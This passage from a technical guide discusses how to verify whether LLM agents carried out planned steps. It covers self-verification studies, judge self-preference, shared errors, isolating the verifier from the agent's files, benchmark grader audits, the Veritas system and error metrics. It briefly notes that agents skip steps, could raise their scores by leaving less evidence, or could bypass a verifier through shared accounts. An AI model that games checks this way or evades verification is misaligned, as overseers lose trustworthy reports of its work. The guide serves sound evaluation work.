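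In a long trace, a verifier can miss decisive evidence that is far from the part it is checking. In one of Sun and colleagues' test cases for VeriCUA, a phone agent had to choose a park, and its final answer read well. A map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of three judges passed the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a 2025 result in which the best long-context model scored 11% at diagnosing errors in 148 annotated traces. Current models should do much better, but diagnosing errors in a whole trace is still harder than answering a narrow question about one step.

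If almost all of a verifier's citations come from the last few actions, it has probably not searched the rest of the trace. The remedy is to give the verifier one step at a time and a tool for searching the trace. A 20-step plan then needs 20 searches, and a keyword search misses evidence that is worded differently. For steps that change a file, a script can list every action that touched the file, so that the verifier can detect, for example, that the agent entered the right amounts at action 40 but overwrote them at action 300.

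The hardest false accept to recognise comes from a verifier that repeats the agent's mistake. For example, a German invoice lists "1.250 €", which means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. The agent enters 1.25, and the verifier opens the invoice, reads the amount the same way and confirms the entry. The record looks the same as the record of a correct verdict, since it shows the right file and a relevant check. The evaluator can expose the error only with a different kind of evidence or a case whose answer they already know.

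### How often agents miss their own errors

Repeated mistakes should be most common when an agent checks its own work, because the same model does the work and checks it in the same conversation. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured how often such checks miss an error. Luo, Wei and colleagues ran ten models three times each on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gave 2,669 usable traces.

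Agents often change their work after checking it, so the final result does not show whether the work was right at the time of the check. The researchers solved this problem in three stages:

1. Three language models read each trace and located the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution that it could have submitted. A majority vote settled most disagreements.
2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. The replay gave a valid result in 98% of cases.
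3. The language models classified the agent's first round of checks after that point as exposing an error, finding no error or giving no usable result.

A check counted as verification only if the agent actively obtained outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Running a test, compiling a program, querying a service or opening an output file counted, but writing "looks correct" did not. The definition is broad, since confirming that a file existed was enough.

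| Model | First solution correct | Errors exposed, of wrong first solutions | Correct, of solutions that passed the agent's check | Repaired, of exposed errors | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
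| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 45% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Average | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, but the checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, so a passed check is weak evidence that a solution is correct. When a check did report an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, which makes a failed check good evidence.

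The four strongest agents caught a smaller share of their own errors than the six weaker ones, but they are not necessarily worse at checking. They made fewer mistakes in their first solutions, and those mistakes were probably harder to see. The solutions they passed were still more likely to be correct than those the weaker agents passed. Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% of its errors, but it made so many that only 30% of the solutions it passed were correct.

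The study counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first failed to notice, which makes the agents look better. It also scored only the first round of checks, which makes them look worse, because a later round could still catch the error. On 20 traces that people had reviewed, the language models that labelled the traces individually matched the corrected labels 77–87% of the time. All ten agents ran in the same simple software, Terminus-2, and the tests checked whether the whole task was right, not whether the agent carried out each step.

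Luo and colleagues then trained three of the Qwen models to get better at checking solutions. Each model worked until it had a complete solution, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. The researchers kept only the successful runs and trained each Qwen model only on what GLM-5.2 did after taking over. For comparison, they also trained the same models on complete runs by GLM-5.2. The table gives the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved.

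| Model | Untrained | Trained on the stronger model's complete runs | Trained on checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Training on complete runs also lowered the models' scores on a separate set of software repairs by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed them by between −2 and +4 points. On average, 5.5 points of the improvement on Terminal-Bench came from better first solutions and 7.2 from finding and repairing errors afterwards. The second figure doesn't separate finding errors from repairing them, so it is unclear how much better the models became at detection. In a further test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% when trained on checks of its own solutions and 29.2% when trained on checks of GLM-5.2's solutions. It may therefore help to train a verifier on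 errors made by the agents it will judge.

### What a separate verifier adds

Zhang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between self-checking and a separate verifier. Four of their designs asked the agent to run checks or recheck its work before finishing. On average, these raised the share of solved tasks by about 4.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 1.2 on software repairs. The four designs with a separate critic raised it by about 7.7 and 5.4 points, roughly four points more on each.

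The critic had its own instructions, started with a fresh conversation and usually came from a different developer than the agent. It was always Qwen3.7-Plus, and two of the seven coding models were also Qwen models, but sharing a model family with the critic had no consistent effect. Averaged over the four critic designs, these two models gained about 15 and 10 points on Terminal-Bench, more than any of the other five. On the software repairs, they gained only about 1 and 4 points, while the others gained between 0 and 17.

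Starting a new conversation may by itself explain part of the benefit. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code patches and rated their correctness. The ratings' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one turn. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. An evaluator should therefore start the verifier in a new conversation, which takes only the extra tokens needed to reread the task and files.

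But a fresh conversation adds no new facts, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out in a theoretical model of multi-agent systems. New facts have to come from the inspection. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons why a verifier running on the same model as the agent can still find errors. The verifier can concentrate on one claim, look up a source the agent never opened, or recompute a number. It can also compare several attempts at the same task and use a checklist built from earlier failures.

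In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, without new evidence. They accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

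Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. It worked better to ask a more specific question when the new answer differed from the accepted one. The researchers turned the difference into a small question about the image, had a fresh copy of the model answer it without seeing either candidate, and used the response to decide between them. This caught 24% of the false accepts but also overturned 12% of the correct accepts.

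For the German invoice, such a question might be whether the other amounts on the page have a comma before the last two digits. These are small models reading difficult images, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a frontier model that can count rows with a program. The technique should still help with steps that depend on interpretation.

### Shared errors and family preference

Choosing a verifier from another developer helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, and so did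 more accurate models, even when they had nothing obvious in common.

Suppose two verifiers each pass 10% of skipped steps. If their errors are independent, both pass 1% of skipped steps, so requiring the second verifier's approval removes 90% of the first one's false accepts. If the second verifier repeats 60% of the first one's false accepts, both pass 6% of skipped steps, and the second check removes only 40% of the false accepts.

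Recent judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two classifiers that return only probabilities. On one classifier's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Each developer's more expensive model repeated the errors too. The judged work was mostly essays, chatbot replies and dialogue, and some of the "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters. Verifiers that inspect files should share fewer errors, but agreement between two of them should not count as two independent confirmations.

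Judges can also be too lenient towards their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest study to step-by-step verification, because it used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. For each judge, the study divided the rate of false passes on the judge's own output by its average rate on output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

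On programming problems, where each criterion was a test the code had to pass, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the criteria correctly overall, so its ratio compares small error rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. A model that misreads a requirement while writing code will probably misread it again while judging, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean favouritism. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

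The preference extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of older open-weight models chose between pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions and placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did.

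*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no family preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored answers against a fixed rubric. Each judge's average scores for the two models' answers differed by about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. But the study used only one model per family, so it could not separate family preference from differences between the individual models.

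The evidence favours using a verifier from a different model family than the agent, particularly if the evaluation compares agents from several developers. Otherwise one agent may get more false accepts than its rivals. But the evidence the verifier uses matters more than which model it is. A model that runs a test and reads the result has much less room to favour an agent than one that judges from the text whether the code would pass. If no suitable outside model is available, a fresh copy of the agent's model with good checks is still worth using.

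### Shared machines and accounts

A verifier with its own model and its own conversation may still depend on files and accounts that the executing agent can change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Git can create several "worktrees", or separate working folders, for one project. They keep the files apart but share branch references and other metadata, so a change the agent makes to a branch can also affect the verifier's worktree. Giving the verifier a frozen, complete copy of the project avoids this but uses some extra disk space.

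*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement in a "software factory", a pipeline that organises many coding-agent runs into continuous delivery of software. Hua built and operates the pipeline alone, for six projects. A separate host outside the agent's sandbox runs the verification and signs a receipt for the result. The receipt names the project and its starting version and contains digests (short fingerprints) of the files and the software environment. It is valid for at most an hour.

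In drills, the system accepted the original receipt and rejected receipts that Hua had altered, let expire or presented with different code. Rejecting these protects the result after the check and prevents an agent from using a pass for one version of its work to approve another.

Hua acknowledges that the checks and the publication of results run on the same virtual machine under the same user account, and that the scheduler holds an administrator token. Anyone with that access could bypass the verifier, though no agent tried to reach it in the drills. The verifier also has to run code that the agent wrote, and Hua's records do not describe how the system keeps that code away from the signing key. The receipts do not list which version of the checks produced the result. There are no production figures yet, so it is unknown whether the arrangement reduces false accepts.

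For most evaluations, a frozen copy removes much of the risk if the verifier also runs under its own account and stores its verdicts where the agent can't access them. When the verifier has to run the agent's code, it does so in a disposable environment with no passwords or keys. This takes some setup but little computing time. A separate machine gives stronger protection, but someone has to reproduce the original software environment on it, and a missing library can make the verifier fail a step that the agent carried out.

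## When the verifier fails a step that was carried out, or cannot tell

A verifier can also fail a step that the agent carried out. This usually happens because the check requires something the step didn't, or because the verifier doesn't find evidence that exists. These errors are easy to overlook because agents skip so many steps that a verdict of "not executed" rarely surprises anyone.

### Checks that ask for too much

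Some verifiers apply a criterion too literally. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find which of a forum's top ten posts about books recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the benchmark failed it because the answer didn't match a stored text. Most of SAURON's disagreements with its human annotators also came from applying criteria strictly. The charity's verifier would make this mistake if it searched the spreadsheet for "1,250.00" and missed "1250". It should compare amounts as numbers and dates as dates, and require exact wording only where the plan does.

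Other checks reject a step done by an equivalent method. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from a well-known set of software repairs, in which the agent had to make a diagram tool use the type information in Python code. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair without a function of that name failed at once.

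An evaluator can find checks that fail correct work by trying them on a correct solution that takes a different route. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests checking programs this way, and for 42 of 48 web tasks it includes a second valid result that differs from the first in a way the instruction permits. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has coding agents revive old software, solves every case exactly as the specification instructs and sees whether the result passes. In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. Models do share mistakes, but an evaluator should check the reference when several agents reach the same number and it is marked wrong.

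A verifier may also penalise a sensible change of plan. Suppose the phone company's agent finds that only 3% of customers cancel. A model that predicts "stays" for everyone would be 97% accurate, so the agent replaces the planned accuracy figure with the number of cancellations its own model correctly predicts. A verifier that follows the plan's wording would fail this step. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports a related result from multi-stage data analyses. Experts read the reports from 32 runs in which agents had gone ahead with a calculation that earlier results had made invalid. In 17 runs, the report relied on the invalid result, but in the other 15 the agent had withheld it or used a substitute that the experts accepted. Checking only the steps taken therefore gives little indication of whether the report is sound. For planned steps, a verifier can avoid wrongly failing sensible revisions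 by accepting those that the trace records with a reason.

### Evidence that the verifier misses or destroys

Sometimes a verifier rejects a correct step because it relies on values from old data. Ning and colleagues had language models write checking programs for one set of data, then reused the programs after changing the data. Two programs for one task had stored the internal number of a user named Elena. When the name belonged to a different user, both programs still looked up the old one and rejected every correct result. Another program required an item's status to be "Active", although the instruction was only to leave the status unchanged. When the starting status was "Dormant", the program rejected agents that left it alone and accepted a wrong change to "Active". To avoid this, a check should read names and values from the starting snapshot each time it runs.

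*StateAct* (2026) requires its checker to find the exact file or database that the task names, and to reject evidence found only in a side file the agent created. This rule prevents false accepts, but it would fail a charity agent that saved the summary under a different name. It therefore suits only plans that specify a location.

Later work can destroy the evidence for earlier steps. In *AOS-Bench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents workloads of 10 or 20 jobs to manage in one shared folder and graded everything at the end. Three of the jobs had to write their answers to the same file, result.txt, and five of the workloads contained two of these jobs. By grading time, the file held only one answer. The two jobs never both passed in any of 75 trials, although each could pass alone. This lowered agents' average scores across the ten 10-job workloads by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points,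 depending on the agent. A snapshot after each step would have preserved both answers. It would also preserve a log that the agent deletes when it cleans up.

In the same benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found 153 scores of zero from graders that had never started, mostly because the testing program pytest was missing. The original benchmarks ran these graders in a separate environment that included pytest, but the new one ran them in the agent's own environment. A trial with the reference solutions did not reveal the problem because some of those solutions install pytest themselves. Another grader, which needed a password for an outside model, gave zero to all 189 attempts, including some in which the agent had clearly produced the required file.

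The researchers found the false zeros by looking for output with no line reporting test results, which is more reliable than searching for particular error messages. Excluding eleven tasks changed the ranking of the five agents on the larger workloads. Kimi-K3 fell from second place to fourth in how well it kept up its success rate when jobs arrived together. When a check does not start, a verifier should mark it "undetermined" and report which package or service was missing, so that somebody can install it and run the check again.

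Verdicts can also vary between runs. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the language-model judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, twice on identical inputs with its randomness setting at zero. The verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, the judge also failed numbers that were 4% off, although its instructions allowed 5%. A short program should do such comparisons. For judgements that need a model, the evaluator can run the verifier three times and record "undetermined" if the verdicts conflict. If the work itself involves chance, as training a model does, the criterion should allow a range of results.

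Finally, the verifier's own commands can damage the work. If it reruns the phone company's train.py in the same folder, the script may overwrite the agent's model, so every later check would examine the verifier's model instead. Google's VeriCUA, by Sun and colleagues, allows only listed commands and rejects arguments that could run others. It also compares a digest of the relevant files before and after each set of checks. If the digests differ, the evaluator should discard the verdicts, restore the snapshot and start again.

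### Audits of graders that rejected correct work

The table lists several audits of failures that automatic graders reported. The first two are OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and its intended replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second. The third is by Dong and colleagues. The last comes from *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which generates coding benchmarks. Engineers reviewed a sample of its grader's verdicts.

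| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | How they chose it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks | The model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts | 59.4% had seriously faulty tests or descriptions |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks | An automatic filter flagged them | AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, and engineers judged 249 broken |
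| Five computer-use benchmarks | 150 runs marked as failures | Random sampling, spread across benchmarks and agents | 10.7% were correct work, 4.7% came from broken tasks and 3.3% were unclear |
| Benchmark Factory | 58 verdicts | A random sample of 30 tasks | 5 were wrong and 13 arguable |

The auditors chose tasks that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests are more likely, so the 59.4% can't be taken as the rate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and any faulty tasks among the 362 unaudited ones would add to that. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

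An overly strict check can favour an agent that has seen the answer in training, because that agent can pass where others fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions. In one, its reasoning included a parameter name that it had learned from the software's release notes.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the two reviews judged 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks to be broken. Some of these tasks had tests that were too weak, so the figures overstate how many would reject correct work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The revision described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs or removes 480 tasks (66%) for faults that include unstated requirements and, again, weak tests.

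Dong and colleagues' figure of 10.7% is the share of failure verdicts that were wrong, not the share of correct runs that graders failed. It also depends on the reviewer. On 104 of the runs, chosen to include every case on which two language models had disagreed, individual reviewers put the share of wrong verdicts (including broken tasks) between 7.7% and 20.2%. Auditors with poor evidence also tend to confirm the grader's mistakes. Without screenshots, one of the two models recognised 8 of the wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other recognised 6 instead of 10.

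In all five wrong verdicts in *Benchmark Factory*, the grader failed a run for lacking details, such as an item's priority, that the task description had left out. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) warns that people who write benchmark tasks may also make the checks too strict on purpose, so that the tasks look hard. Its organisers had the task writers explain each failed run by GPT-6 Astra, then checked the explanations against the traces and output files. They found correct results that the verifier or a reviewing agent had failed. Reading failed runs takes time and expertise, but I know of no easier way to find out that a criterion is wrong.

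Verifiers written by language models also err towards rejection. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 configurations of agents that wrote checking programs. In every configuration, the programs accepted valid work less reliably than they rejected invalid work. Most of the false rejections it analysed came from programs that rejected every case of their task. If a criterion fails every agent, the evaluator should therefore test the criterion before drawing conclusions about the agents.

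### Veritas

Veritas is a system for writing verifiers without a reference answer. A coding agent receives the task and its starting files, and writes a program that will later return pass or fail. It sees no solution, official tests or labels, and no attempt at the task exists yet. Zhang, Bai and colleagues add three aids to an ordinary coding agent, OpenCode:

- An *evidence header* lists what the verifier will be able to see. If the stored data can settle a requirement, the agent's messages can't overrule them. If nothing on the list can settle it, the program must leave it unchecked and not invent a criterion.
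- A *rule library* holds 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service. The coding agent looks up those that apply. It uses the library only when the verifier will see the trace.
- Nine *authoring principles* say how to write the checks. The program must fail an attempt that does nothing or only claims success, and pass a correct one that looks different from what its writer expected.

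The main guard against overly strict checks is the *weakest-comparison principle*, which requires each check to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. Before writing a check, the agent asks whether a correct solution in a different form would pass, and loosens or removes the check if not. A separate test then runs the finished program. If the program crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it. No similar test checks whether the program accepts a correct attempt, because no correct attempt is available.

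The researchers compared the programs' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official verdict looked unreliable. They measured agreement with κ*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. A missing verdict counts as wrong. One model, GLM-5.2, wrote all the programs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts judged | Veritas | OpenCode without the aids | Best of seven ordinary agents |
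|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 58 | 166 | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 138 | 435 | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 33 | 189 | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 39 | 219 | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Veritas leads the best ordinary agent by 0.03 to 0.08. That lead is not much, given that two runs of the same Claude Code setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.083 and the researchers ran most configurations once. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them. Veritas's gain over unaided OpenCode on customer service is more convincing.

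Even with these precautions, Veritas is far too strict on command-line tasks. It rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, or about 15 of 33. Seven of the 189 attempts received no verdict, but even if all seven were reference solutions, Veritas wrongly rejected at least 11 of the 33.

By comparison, Luo and colleagues found that agents checking their own work on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench passed 90% of their correct first solutions. The tasks differ, and lenient checks also pass wrong work, but an agent that can see the finished files needs to guess less about what they should look like.

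The authoring principles matter most on customer service. Without them, κ* fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below OpenCode with no aids, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Removing the rule library lowered κ* to 0.472, and removing the evidence header lowered it to 0.726.

One customer-service task shows how a missing rule causes a false reject. A silver member of an airline's loyalty scheme booked a basic-economy ticket and asked for all her free baggage. Without the aids, Claude Code saw that no basic-economy booking in the database had a bag, concluded that the allowance was zero, and failed a booking that correctly included one free bag. With the aids, it found a rule that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy. That rule did not settle the basic-economy allowance, but Claude Code guessed correctly that it was one bag and passed the booking.

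In a biology task, the agent had to mark certain positions in protein sequences where the amino acid is cysteine. Two ordinary coding agents built their own predicted answers into their verifiers. Both predictions were wrong, so both verifiers rejected the reference solution. Veritas checked only the format and whether each marked position held a cysteine, and it accepted the reference solution. This looser check would also accept a list of the wrong cysteines, but no attempt in the test set was wrong in that way.

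Human-written verifiers in the same study were more often too lenient. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the official checks gave full marks to an incomplete repair. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audits, which started from tasks that models failed and so tended to reveal overly strict tests. The *Veritas* researchers made incomplete solutions, which reveal lenient ones.

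### When "undetermined" is the right verdict

A verifier should return "undetermined" when the evidence fits both the agent having carried out the step and the agent having skipped it. For example, without a trace of the agent's actions, a verifier can't tell that the phone company's data dictionary went unread. The verdict is wrong if the verifier hasn't looked for evidence, or if it has found clear evidence and is being cautious.

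Forcing a verifier to choose between yes and no can cause errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes language models that had to say whether an event had happened, and sometimes gave confident wrong answers when their evidence lacked the crucial fact. The paper proposes letting the models abstain, and sending a question for review if two abstain and one votes yes.

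The verifier should record why it couldn't reach a verdict, because the remedies differ. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which audits medical reasoning in patient records, separates missing data from medical ambiguity. For a planned step, the verifier needs another source of evidence if data is missing, or a clearer criterion if the existing one is ambiguous. *AgentProofBench* separates "unknown" from "error", its label for a program that crashes or runs out of time. An error means the verifier needs to be repaired.

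*CliniCARE-Bench* measures misuse of the verdict in both directions:

- Over-commitment rate = definite verdicts on undeterminable cases / all undeterminable cases.
- Over-abstention rate = undetermined verdicts on determinable cases / all determinable cases.

Whether a case counts as determinable depends on its reference label, so labelers must use the same evidence the verifier had. Otherwise, a labeler with extra information will mark a case as determinable when the verifier had too little evidence to tell, and the verifier's justified abstention will be counted as a mistake.

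### Counting undetermined steps

Suppose a verifier judges 100 steps and marks 70 as executed, 15 as not executed and 15 as undetermined. The reported completion rate depends on how the evaluator treats the undetermined steps.

| Treatment of undetermined steps | Calculation | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 70 / 85 | About 82% |
| Count them as passes | 85 / 100 | 85% |

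If the other 85 verdicts are right, the true rate lies between 70% and 85%. Gaps in the evidence lower the agent's score if undetermined steps count as failures and raise it if they count as passes. Leaving those steps out gives the true rate only if the agent carried out the same share of them as of the others. That is doubtful, because undetermined steps are often of a particular kind, such as reading a document.

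How the evaluator counts undetermined steps can change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent has 60 steps executed, 10 not executed and 30 undetermined. If undetermined steps count as failures, it scores 60%, behind the first agent. It moves ahead if the evaluator leaves them out, with about 86%, or counts them as passes, with 90%. An agent could therefore raise its score under either of the last two rules by leaving less evidence.

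How to count a missing verdict also depends on what the evaluator is measuring. Veritas counts one as an error, which is reasonable for comparing verifiers, since a verifier that returns no verdict is useless. But it would be unfair to count it against an executing agent whose work the verifier could not open. This happened with VeriCUA, whose abstentions were counted as failures even when the agent had succeeded.

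An evaluator who leaves out a step because its check is broken should leave it out for every agent. Zhu and colleagues did this with their eleven tasks, because if they had kept the runs in which a grader happened to start, the comparison between agents would have depended on luck. For other undetermined steps, the evaluator should publish all three counts and have a person examine as many as time allows. If a person settles all 15 in the example and finds that the agent carried out 9, the completion rate is 79%.

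## Measuring how often the verifier is right

An evaluator can find a verifier's error rates by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, but good labels take time and money. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), software experts marked every error in 148 agent traces. Each trace took 30–40 minutes and cost $12.66. At that pace, two people labelling the same 100 traces would need almost 60 hours each, so the choice of which steps to label matters.

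### Building the test set

The evaluator should label both the steps that the verifier passed and the steps it failed. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates practice runs for agents that operate computer screens, uses a language model as a verifier to filter out unsuccessful runs. People judged 100 of the accepted runs and agreed with the verifier on 87, which suggests that about one in eight accepted runs is doubtful. This doesn't show how many failed runs the verifier caught or how many good ones it rejected, because nobody labelled any rejected runs.

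Labelling a purely random sample is wasteful if agents skip few steps. Suppose the charity's verifier has judged 1,000 steps, passing 900 and failing 100. The evaluator can label all 100 failed steps and a random 180 of the 900 passed ones, then multiply the number of skipped steps found in the passed sample by five. If 40 of the failed steps and 2 of the 180 passed ones were skipped, the verifier caught 40 skipped steps and missed an estimated 10.

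The people who write the labels shouldn't see the verifier's verdicts. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value. They then tested detectors, programs that label traces by fixed rules. One of the researchers reviewed 90 traces with the detectors' labels on screen, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels with one click. The detector for correct answers scored 67 out of 67, all from these confirmations. Two people who later labelled 40 random traces without seeing the labels also agreed with it every time, so the perfect score was probably accurate. But a worse detector could have received the same score from one-click confirmations.

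At least two people should label each step independently, with a rule for settling disputes. For SAURON, the verifier for personal-assistant work, Sanayei and colleagues had two annotators judge every criterion and a senior annotator decide where they differed. Dong and colleagues needed less human time to audit 150 computer-use runs. Two language models from different companies first labelled all the runs independently. Two groups of people then independently judged the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed, and a majority vote settled disputes. The other 46 runs kept the models' labels, which may include mistakes that both models made.

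If annotators often disagree, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone scores a verifier against it. The two people who labelled traces for Adeniji and colleagues also had to decide whether the agent had verified its work. Their agreement on that question had a kappa of only 0.29, so no detector could match both of them.

Annotators may also disagree because one question covers two things. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected separate human labels for how well an agent worked and whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets full marks for its work, even though the task failed. For a planned step, annotators should label separately whether the agent carried it out and whether the result was correct.

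The evaluator should then report error rates separately for each kind of step. Suppose that, of the 50 skipped steps in the charity example, 40 should have changed a file and 10 only required reading. A verifier that catches 38 of the skipped file changes and 2 of the skipped reading steps has an overall catch rate of 80%, but it misses 8 of the 10 reading steps and so is of little use for checking whether the agent read anything.

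A verifier's error rate also depends on which agent it is checking. One detector in the arithmetic study counted any repeated calculation as a deliberate check. It disagreed with the human reviewer on 14 of 81 traces, and ten of those came from one model, nemotron-3-ultra, which often got stuck in loops. There were no disagreements on traces from three of the six models. A verifier's accuracy on one collection of runs may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. The evaluator that came with WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, agreed with people on 85.3% of runs in its original validation. On the runs that Rosset and colleagues collected, it marked at least 45% of the failed runs as successful.

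Labels used to improve a verifier no longer give a fair estimate of its error rates. After the human review, Adeniji and colleagues revised the detector that decides whether a wrong calculator value affected the answer. Its agreement with the reviewer on the same traces rose from 14 of 18 to 18 of 18. They say the revised score should be read as an upper bound. Sanayei and colleagues avoided this problem by developing SAURON on 50 runs that are not in the test set.

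### Error rates and summary scores

If the evaluator had labelled all 1,000 steps in the charity example and found the estimates exact, the counts would be as follows.

| | The agent skipped the step | The agent carried out the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: not executed** | *a* = 40 | *c* = 60 |
| **Verdict: executed** | *b* = 10 | *d* = 890 |

The usual measures are calculated from these four numbers and their total *N*. Precision and F1 require choosing a positive class, which here is the skipped steps.

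- False-accept rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*) = 10/50 = 20%. The other 80% is the catch rate, also known as recall.
- False-reject rate = *c* / (*c* + *d*) = 60/950, or about 6%.
- Precision = *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 40/100 = 40%. This is the share of failed steps that the agent really skipped.
- F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 80/150, or about 0.53. It combines precision and recall and ignores *d*.
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)], or about 0.54. It runs from −1 to 1 and uses all four numbers.
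- Cohen's kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50. Here *p*ₒ = (*a* + *d*) / *N* is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)] / *N*² is the agreement expected by chance.

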